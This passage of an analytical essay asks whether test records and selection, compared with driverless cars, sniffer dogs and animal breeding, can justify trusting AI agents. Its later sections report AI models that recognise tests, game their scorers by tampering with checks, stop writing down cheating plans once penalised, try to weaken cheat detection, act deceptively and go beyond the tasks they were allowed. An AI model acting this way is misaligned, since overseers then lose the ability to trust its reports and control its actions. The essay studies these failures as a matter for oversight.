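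These results concern extremely low failure rates, and testing can show much more when the requirement is modest. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidance for nuclear plants under which nobody may assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli found that slow systems are also easier to test. If software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough even for their strict requirement. For the same reason, an AI system that makes one important decision a day is easier to test than an autopilot, provided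 that somebody can tell a right decision from a wrong one just as quickly.

Regulators approved airliner software without proof from testing. *Design for Validation* cites the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, who admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had already certified. Littlewood and Strigini describe the guidance for airliner software at the time as requiring very low failure rates while using some other, insufficient method to certify the software. That method was good practice in design and documentation. The A320's first passengers therefore relied on engineers who could read the code and follow the design, because the aircraft did not yet have its long service record. This makes flight software a weaker example of safe reliance on behaviour alone.

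### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to cars. American drivers at the time killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars did no worse on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

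The record has since grown a great deal. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95 per cent. Waymo raised the human figure for all injury crashes to include the estimated 32 per cent not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

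This total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not establish that the cars cause fewer deaths, because Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires miles without a death. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's Phoenix service, mentions one death among crashes reported between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. If that death counts as a failure, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so someone has to decide whether it counts. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

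An outside study supports the main result on a smaller scale. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. But Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The institute's own account, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often their cars crash, and Waymo's record cannot support conclusions about the whole industry.

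Critics also question the comparison with human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's new cars, with their expensive sensors, are compared with human-driven vehicles that include old ones, so part of the reduction in accidents may come from automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall figures can understate the importance of unusual cases. Both points have some merit, but neither makes it likely that Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do on the streets where they now operate.

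Waymo's cars are a good example for defenders of the comparison. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93, and we can see this without knowing how the software represents a pedestrian. But the result applies only to the tested conditions, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers ordinary streets, not freeways. *Data* reports that in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars deal with construction sites.

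Waiting for a complete record has drawbacks too. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that allowing imperfect cars on the road might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash might provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

### Dogs that alerted to nothing

A long record can also mislead if something other than the system's ability produced the successes. In 2011 Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested 18 teams of police handlers and dogs trained to find drugs or explosives. Each team searched four rooms in a church twice, for a total of 144 searches. The researchers told the handlers that the rooms might contain target scents and that a piece of red paper would mark the scent in some of them. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

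One room had only the red paper, which could influence the handler. Another had only hidden sausages and tennis balls, which could distract the dog. A third had both, with the paper at the site of a decoy, and the fourth had neither. The handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches ended without one. In rooms with the paper, the reported alerts clustered at the marked spot. The handlers' expectations influenced where the alerts occurred more than the sausages and toys did.

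The experiment doesn't show how often these dogs find real drugs, because there were none to find. It also doesn't show whether the dogs responded to their handlers' unconscious cues or the handlers saw alerts that the dogs hadn't given. Either way, if a handler knows where the examiner has hidden the drugs, a dog can pass the test without smelling them. Its record then shows that the pair succeeds when the handler knows where the drugs are, but the police need to know whether the pair can find them when she doesn't.

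Everyday work may not correct the error. When a dog alerts at a car and the police find nothing, the handler can suppose that someone removed the drugs earlier and left the smell behind, so the false alert doesn't go on record as a failure. A misleading record can be replaced with a better one by testing the dog when neither the handler nor anyone else in the room knows the answer. This avoids both problems and doesn't require anyone to understand how a dog perceives smells.

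### Relying on what works without knowing why

Some philosophers argue that relying on tested but unexplained systems is normal practice. In a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*, the ethicist Alex John London applied this view to medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain. London argued that theories about why a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong, so careful evidence that it works can be a better guide than an explanation. But he said regulators should limit a machine learning system to the specific tasks for which its accuracy and reliability have been tested.

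The history of aspirin also provides an objection. The drug had been sold for about eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness of the brain and liver that strikes children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Millions of successful doses had not revealed a harm confined to one small group. In London's defence, epidemiologists found the link by comparing children with and without the syndrome, and they didn't need to know the mechanism. Further observation revealed the harm, but some children had already died.

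An AI example poses a harder problem for him. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project from the 1990s that trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler program that people could read, trained on the same data, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Past patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The team chose not to use the neural network, since it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody had noticed.

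London's condition covers this case in principle, because predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding who needs care. But somebody had to notice the difference, and here people noticed it by reading the simpler program. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could also have revealed it, but patients would have been harmed.

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave a more general defence in 2018, writing about computer simulations whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They said researchers can judge this by checking the program against its mathematics and against measurements, seeing whether different models of the same thing agree, considering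 the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and drawing on expert judgment.

Only the history is a track record in the ordinary sense, and the rest involves people examining how the simulation works or what it represents. This makes the position more plausible for simulations but offers less support for relying on behaviour alone.

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, an old objection that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. We can describe the process behind any result in many ways, and each description has its own record. The agent that files invoices is an instance of "this model reading English invoices", "this model reading documents" and "models made by this company", which may have very different failure rates. Physics helps engineers choose the relevant description for a simulation of air flowing over a wing, because they know that air behaves differently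 near the speed of sound. Nobody has a comparable theory of which changes affect a language model's reliability.

### Testing many copies of one model

A record is much easier to build for advanced AI than for dogs or aircraft, because developers can copy a model and run three million tests in a short time. If the model passes them all, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below one in a million. The developers can also hide the right answers from everyone involved in the tests.

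More testing shifts the doubt to the tests themselves. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and observe that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main question then became whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the means of judging the answers was trustworthy. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

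Their point about judging the answers matters for AI. Nobody can read three million reviewed contracts, so developers often use another AI model to grade the output. If both models wrongly treat a certain kind of penalty clause as harmless, the grader will count each mistake as a success, and more tests will make the mistaken conclusion look better supported.

Copies of one model also fail together. The 3/n rule limits the average failure rate but not how the failures are spread over time. Suppose that 10,000 human clerks and 10,000 copies of one model each handle one tax form a day, and that both groups average one mistake per 10,000 forms over a year. The clerks' mistakes will mostly fall on different days. The copies might work perfectly until the tax office changes a form, and then make most of the year's mistakes that morning.

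American telephone switches reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990 (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The switches ran the same software, and a fault in it made each switch that recovered from a problem disrupt its neighbours. Much of the long-distance network failed for about nine hours. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused another correlated failure, disabling millions of Windows computers.

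Using models from different companies helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. Two systems that failed independently, each once in a thousand cases, would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input makes another's more likely.

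### New versions and new tasks

A dog that has worked well for five years will be the same dog next year, apart from age and illness, but AI companies replace their models every few months. The old record still counts for something when the new model comes from similar data and methods, but Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. OpenAI's tests show the difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor.

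They also give a formula for this situation. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we start with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a company has released ten models without a serious accident, the estimated chance that the next will also avoid one is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The remaining one in twelve chance of an accident stays the same however many millions of tasks each earlier model completed. The calculation assumes that each release has the same chance of success, and Littlewood and Strigini think such assumptions are probably optimistic. AI has an advantage here too, because developers can rerun every old test on a new model overnight. This rebuilds the part of the record that came from tests, but experience from real use takes longer to replace.

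The tasks change as well. Waymo's cars have one job, yet a construction site on a freeway was different enough to require a pause. A general AI agent may draft letters on Monday and negotiate with suppliers on Tuesday because somebody typed a new instruction. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people tested a system and those in which they use it. London's condition would require separate tests for the new job, but companies buy general agents largely to avoid preparing for each job.

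People may also search for failures deliberately. The 3/n rule holds only if tasks are drawn at random, but a fraudster who wants an agent to approve a false invoice will try hundreds of wordings until one works. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary tasks may happen every day once somebody has discovered how to cause it.

### When a model recognises the test

The rule also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that did not. Their software recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Passing the official test, however many times, was therefore no evidence of low emissions on the road.

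Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose. The corresponding problem with language models can arise without anyone intending it. It is called evaluation awareness, meaning that an AI system recognises it is being tested. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, and invented test scenarios often look artificial.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

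The result looks excellent, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common. Some covert actions remained even after training. The percentages do not show how often the models act covertly in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke such behaviour.

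Other measurements from 2025 suggest that the ability to recognise tests was already common. Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. In pairs of one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for human judges and 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, because it could do so without writing it, although interpretability tools may sometimes detect this. All these models are at least a year old.

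A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the evidence from a clean record. In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises a test and fails at some fixed rate otherwise. Only the unrecognised tests then provide evidence about real use, so n in the 3/n rule must count only those. The table shows what 3,000 tests without a failure would establish in this case.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Failure rate in use that the record excludes |
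|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | above 0.1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1,500 | above 0.2 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 300 | above 1 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 30 | above about 10 per cent |
| All | 0 | none |

If an AI recognises half the tests, its record loses little of its value as evidence. The record becomes useless only when the AI recognises nearly all of them. This calculation may still overstate the record's value. High-stakes tests, such as an opportunity to copy company secrets, are the most likely to look artificial because developers can't stage them with real secrets. The unrecognised tests may then consist mostly of routine work, and the record would provide the least evidence about the behaviour that worries people most.

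A model may behave better in a test without any bad intent, because it has learned that test-like questions call for caution, much as a driver slows down when she sees an examiner's clipboard. Whatever the reason, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Checks during real use

Engineers at West Virginia University helped to expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They did not need access to the cars' software. People who rely on AI can do something similar by checking the work it does for them in real use.

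If a company picks 3,000 of an agent's completed tasks at random each month and finds no failures, the 3/n rule applies directly to that sample. The agent did not know which tasks the company would check, so it could not have saved its best behaviour for those. The company can also insert occasional test tasks copied from old real ones, or give a new model last month's work and compare the results. If a model cannot tell these tests from ordinary work, it cannot behave well only when tested.

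These methods restore much of the evidence, but they have limits. Inspectors have to recognise a failure, which is harder when checking a legal judgment than when measuring exhaust gas. A random sample will rarely include an unusual case. A month of clean work also doesn't show what the agent would do with an opportunity it hasn't yet had, such as access to the company's bank account.

Checking an agent's work while it is in use also finds errors only after they have happened. If an agent misfiles one invoice in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors, and the company can correct the others once it knows to look. But if the agent's first serious failure is to empty the company's accounts, its record will contain no serious failure until the money is gone.

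## Selection over generations in breeding, business and model training

A short record of good behaviour can justify reliance if people already had good reasons for confidence, as breeding gives them with dogs. Someone who buys a Labrador puppy has no record of its behaviour, but she knows that for many generations people have mostly bred from the Labradors they could live with. This process, selection, requires individuals that differ, a test that separates them, and a rule that only those that pass produce the next generation. Nobody has to know what selection changes inside the animal, so in principle it could make a system safe even if its concepts differ from ours.

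Defenders of the comparison can argue that AI developers do something similar when they train and test many versions of a model and release the best. The protection this gives depends on how closely each generation resembles the last and on what the test measures. Animal breeders have studied both in detail.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with the equation

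R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole population. R, the response, is the difference between the offspring's average and that same population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on, and ranges from 0 to 1. If some pigs are heavier than others only because they ate more, the heritability of weight in that herd is zero, and breeding from the heavy ones will not make the next generation heavier.

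Goddard and Beilharz (1982), in *Genetic and Environmental Factors Affecting the Suitability of Dogs as Guide Dogs*, analysed the records of 1,031 dogs that an Australian guide-dog association had placed with volunteers to raise. The association had bred some of the dogs itself, and the public had donated the others as puppies. Fearfulness was the most common reason for rejecting a dog. Trainers rejected 43.9 per cent of the donated dogs for it, against 26.8 per cent of the association's own. Goddard and Beilharz estimated the heritability of rejection for fear at 0.46.

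Suppose that the donated dogs represent the general population, and that the association bred only from dogs that were not too fearful to pass. The rejection rate among the parents is then zero, so

S = 43.9 percentage points

R = 0.46 × 43.9 ≈ 20 percentage points

The equation predicts that trainers would reject about 24 per cent of the offspring for fear, close to the 26.8 per cent they did reject. The match is partly luck, because the two groups of dogs differed in sex and year of birth. Once Goddard and Beilharz allowed for this, the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 12 or 13. The heritability estimate is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.13. If the true figure were 0.33, the predicted gain would be about 14 points.

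A second round should have removed about 11 more points, and a third a few more. The association's own dogs qualified twice as often as donated ones (38 per cent against 19), but this advantage did not grow over the years. Goddard and Beilharz think this was probably because the association kept bringing in breeding dogs from outside. Most of its puppies were therefore only one generation of selection away from ordinary Labradors.

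Upbringing mattered too. *Genetics of traits which determine the suitability of dogs as guide-dogs* (1983), by the same researchers, used trainers' records of a partly different group of dogs. Of the dogs the association bred and raised, 47 per cent qualified, compared with 33 per cent of dogs donated as puppies and raised the same way, and 19 per cent of dogs donated as adults. Breeding and upbringing seem to have helped about equally, although some owners may have given away adult dogs because they were difficult.

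### What the test measures

Breeders can select only for traits they can measure. In the 1983 study, six trainers watched the same nine dogs on one walk each and scored them separately. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.70 for nervousness but only 0.12 for aggression and 0 for willingness to work. This was a harder test than usual, because trainers normally know a dog for about three weeks before scoring it. Still, an association that chose its breeding dogs by these scores could have steadily reduced nervousness but reduced aggression very little.

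Guide-dog schools and breeders have put a lot of work into better tests. At The Seeing Eye, an American guide-dog school, one trainer scored every dog's trainability from 1983 to 2007, and a single successor has done it since, according to Thorsrud, Evans and colleagues (2025) in *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits*. *Advancing Genetic Selection and Behavioral Genomics of Working Dogs Through Collaborative Science* reports that working-dog breeders around the world took ten years to develop a shared behaviour checklist.

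Selecting for a test score sometimes raises the score without improving the ability it is meant to predict. The Institute of Canine Biology describes more than ten years of records from a guide-dog centre that chose its breeding dogs by their scores on puppy tests. Later puppies scored better, but no more of them finished the training. The review *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs* reports a newer study of eleven traits in six-week-old puppies. Four traits were moderately heritable, so breeders could have selected for them, but none predicted which puppies would succeed as guide dogs.

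Further gains may also be harder to get. In *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers*, Riser, Russenberger and colleagues (2026) estimated heritabilities of only 0.08 to 0.21 for 17 behaviour traits in guide dogs. They suggest that earlier selection may have used up some of the genetic variation, and that the environment strongly affects many of these traits. They also cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of dogs assessed for assistance work graduate, and that most failures are due to behaviour. So after decades of breeding, schools still test every dog and turn many away, and a blind handler relies on that test as well as on the dog's ancestry.

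### Belyaev's foxes

The best-known experiment in selecting for friendliness began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the parents only for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into classes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails at people. By the sixth generation, they had added a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of the pups by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per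 cent of the population after 30 to 35 generations. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so handling could not explain the change.

The breeder's equation helps explain the speed. In later years the team let only 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. If tameness follows a bell curve, such parents are on average about 1.75 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) tamer than their generation. Trut reports that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to people was genetic. The equation multiplies these two figures, giving a gain of about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. This is only approximate, because the gain shrinks as a population loses variation.

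Selecting foxes for their outward behaviour also changed them internally. After 12 generations, the selected foxes had a little over half as much of certain stress hormones in their blood as a control group, and after about 30 generations the level had halved again. The experimenters judged the foxes only by how they reacted to a hand, but they bred animals that were less afraid of it. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, describes a small study with similar results, in which foxes from a line selected for more than 30 generations were less fearful, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol, than ordinary Finnish farm foxes.

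Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) argue in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that Belyaev's foxes were not wild, although popular accounts often say he turned wild animals into pets within a few decades. The foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows a fur promoter holding one of these foxes in his arms, and the same man supplied 65 pairs to the Soviet Union in 1928. Belyaev later picked the calmest animals he could find. On this account, he increased the frequency of a friendliness that some of the foxes already had.

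Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ from the others in heritable ways. They mainly challenge the claim that selecting for tameness alone produces floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats, and other biologists have disputed their criteria for judging this. Kukekova (2012) reports that after a century of captive breeding, most farm foxes still responded to people with fear and aggression until experimenters deliberately selected against it. This is a reason not to attribute too much of the foxes' tameness to the earlier farming.

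The objection matters for the comparison because it shows how much the result depends on the starting population. When Belyaev's group tried the same experiment with wild-caught river otters, few bred, and the experiment ended.

### Elephants

People have used Asian elephants for thousands of years to haul timber, fight wars and walk in processions, but have hardly ever bred them selectively, and have caught many in the wild. In Myanmar's timber camps, the elephants roam the forest at night, and the females often mate with wild bulls. Elephants also breed too slowly for a project like Belyaev's. A female usually has her first calf in her teens, after a pregnancy of nearly two years. Belyaev's team needed ten generations before 18 per cent of their foxes were elite, and ten generations of elephants would take about two centuries.

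A working elephant is tame but not domesticated. Its handlers have trained it, often over many years, to respond to spoken commands and touches, and they usually have a long record of how that animal behaves. But its ancestors were not selected for living safely among people, and bulls go through periods of raised hormones called musth, when they can turn on handlers they have known for years.

John Lehnhardt, who worked with elephants in American zoos, estimated in 1991 that elephants were killing about one handler a year in the United States, out of roughly 600. At that rate, a handler who worked for thirty years would have about a 5 per cent chance of being killed by an elephant. The estimate rests on few deaths, in zoos and circuses where people shared the elephants' space. Most accredited American zoos have since made the work safer by putting a barrier between keepers and elephants,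 because they could not change the elephants themselves.

### Firms that survive

Firms also face a kind of selection. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition keeps the firms that make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer would later find travellers still moving only on that road and might conclude that they had planned their route well.

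Bankruptcy removes firms that cannot pay their debts. In the United States, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five, though many owners close for other reasons. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1965 that when a company is run badly, its share price falls, so outsiders can take it over and replace the managers. Firms also copy successful rivals, which spreads good practice along with whatever else those rivals happened to do.

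These processes select for solvency, a high share price and the appearance of success. A restaurant that often makes its customers ill will probably close, because they notice and eat elsewhere. If two dye factories compete and one saves money by emptying its waste into a river, the cleaner factory is more likely to fail, because the people who drink the water are not the polluter's customers. Cigarette makers stayed profitable for decades while they concealed what they knew about addiction.

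Selection by profit also protects poorly against rare disasters. Before 2008 the American insurer AIG sold protection against defaults on bonds and loans, including many backed by mortgages. While few borrowers defaulted, it collected fees and paid out little. A more cautious rival would have looked less profitable in each of those years. When the housing market collapsed, the US government committed up to 182 billion dollars to rescue AIG.

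### Software that ages

People abandon programs that don't work, and engineers patch the ones that remain. Patching is more precise than breeding, because the engineer finds the cause of a fault and changes that part of the code. Old software should therefore have fewer faults, and to some extent it does. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined 7.5 years of security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take particular care over security. People reported fewer flaws in the oldest code over time, but the decline was slow. Half of the flaws present from the start took at least 2.6 years to be found.

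Users report faults that get in their way, so patching mostly improves what users notice. In 2012 a programmer's mistake entered OpenSSL, a library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The mistake let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. The websites still worked normally, so users had no reason to complain. Researchers looking for security problems found the flaw, now known as Heartbleed, two years later.

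### How training resembles breeding

Training a language model resembles patching and breeding more than either resembles competition between firms. In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word of a text. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Meta planned 1.2 million such steps for the largest version of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Belyaev's foxes had gone through 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut's later account, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. A breeder also has to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas the training program calculates which changes would help.

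Reinforcement learning, a later stage, is closer to breeding. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The scorer may be a person, another model that imitates people's ratings, or a set of automatic checks on a computer program. In each case the score is a proxy, as the puppy tests were. It is a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants.

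A simple version of the method shows how a proxy can go wrong. Suppose developers ask a model for 100 attempts at writing a program, keep those that pass the automatic checks, and train the model until its next attempts resemble them. The model makes 90 honest attempts, a third of which pass. In the other 10 it tampers with the checks, and all of these pass. The developers keep 30 honest attempts and 10 cheats, so cheating rises from 10 per cent of attempts to 25 per cent. Because cheats pass three times as often as honest attempts, cheating rises to 50, 75 and 90 per cent in the next three rounds, even if no one wants this and the model has no motive to cheat.

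By the same arithmetic, if a better scorer catches two-thirds of the cheats, they pass no more often than honest attempts, and cheating stays at 10 per cent. If it catches nine in ten, cheating falls to about 3 per cent after one round and 1 per cent after two. A real model would also get better at honest programming, which would reduce the advantage of cheating. But any kind of cheat that the scorer never catches would keep spreading.

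### When models exploit their scoring

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had done this in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. In one task, the model had to make a program faster and instead altered the clock that timed it. On a wider set of tasks the rate was below 1 per cent. METR thought one likely reason for the difference was that the model could see how the scoring worked in the research tasks.

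METR also asked o3 whether the user had wanted this kind of cheating, and it answered no all ten times. This suggests that o3 cheated even though it could apply the human concept of cheating correctly, so the fault in this case was not a difference between its concepts and ours.

Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured the habit more directly in October 2025. They altered the checks on programming tasks to contradict the instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions, so they counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the test. Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on some tasks.

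Developers can try to train the habit away, but some methods can hide it instead. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model whose chain of thought included plans to cheat. When they penalised it for writing such plans, they selected against the visible sign of cheating, and in many cases the model kept cheating without mentioning it.

A model that learns reward hacking can also acquire other traits. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported training a model on programming exercises in which cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse in unrelated tests, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to weaken a program for detecting such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated in them, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. Breeders have no comparable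 way to separate traits that appear together.

All these models date from 2025, but newer systems still have the problem. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

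In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

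Selection happened before release in this case, as OpenAI tested a new variant and kept it from the public when it failed. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. OpenAI gave up a model that was better than its predecessor in other respects.

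Those improvements may be connected to the failure. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the new model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is complete. An agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will sometimes keep going when it should have asked, and Jain described the balance between persisting and asking as difficult. Guide-dog breeders had an easier task in this respect, because Goddard and Beilharz found no conflicts between the traits they wanted and expected to improve them together.

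OpenAI also plans to keep refining the underlying model and may build later versions on it. A guide-dog school would normally stop breeding from a dog that failed for such reasons. OpenAI's choice makes sense if the fault arose in a late stage of training that the company can redo. It said it would investigate the cause. If the fault comes from the underlying model, later versions may inherit it, and their passing the same tests would be weaker evidence that it was gone.

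### Is a trained model domesticated?

Considerable evidence supports the view that training can replace domestication. Breeders produced reliable dogs using crude tests on a few puppies at a time, with no knowledge of genes. AI developers can run millions of tests, return to an earlier version when something goes wrong, and change one behavior while leaving most others alone. They also have a promising starting point. Belyaev's foxes came from farms where people had already handled their ancestors, and a language model similarly begins with a vast stock of human writing, including a great deal about how decent people behave. Developers can also withdraw a faulty version from every customer at once, which no breeder could do.

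A critic can reply that dogs showed they could be trusted by living with people. Owners got rid of dogs that bit children, so they often selected directly for the behavior they cared about. ChatGPT, by contrast, appeared in November 2022, and companies replace their models so quickly that most versions are in wide use for only months. Users also select for behavior that is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the weight it gave to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

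Some evidence suggests that training can leave a model closer to a tame elephant than to a dog, whose several thousand years of breeding are not undone by a few minutes of contrary training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. That was an early model, and OpenAI has since added protections.

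The critic's better argument is that a language model may pass a test without having the trait being selected for, as Baker's model did when it stopped writing down its plans. A fox that stayed calm when a hand reached into its cage was very probably calm, because foxes cannot work out what the experimenter is looking for and fake it. More capable models are likely to find more ways to pass without the trait, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Better scorers can block many of these ways, so training should work best against faults that happen often and that somebody can check.

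Selection should work least well against rare faults. If trainers reject every dog that shows a certain fault, and one dog in 10,000 shows it, the selected parents differ from the population by at most 0.01 percentage points. By the breeder's equation, the next generation can improve by no more than that, even with a heritability of 1. AI developers, unlike breeders, can get around this limit by staging the rare situation thousands of times in training. Whether the result carries over to the real situation depends on how closely the staged one resembles it.

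## Limits on the harm an agent can do

People who cannot rule out that an animal or a program will one day do the wrong thing can still limit its power, so that the mistake does little harm. American zoos, for example, put a barrier between elephants and their keepers. The barrier works whatever mood a bull is in, and nobody has to know how he sees the keeper.

Much of the safety in the familiar cases comes from the agents' limited power. A confused guide dog can lead one person into the road, but it cannot endanger thousands of people at once.

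### Two agents that pay invoices

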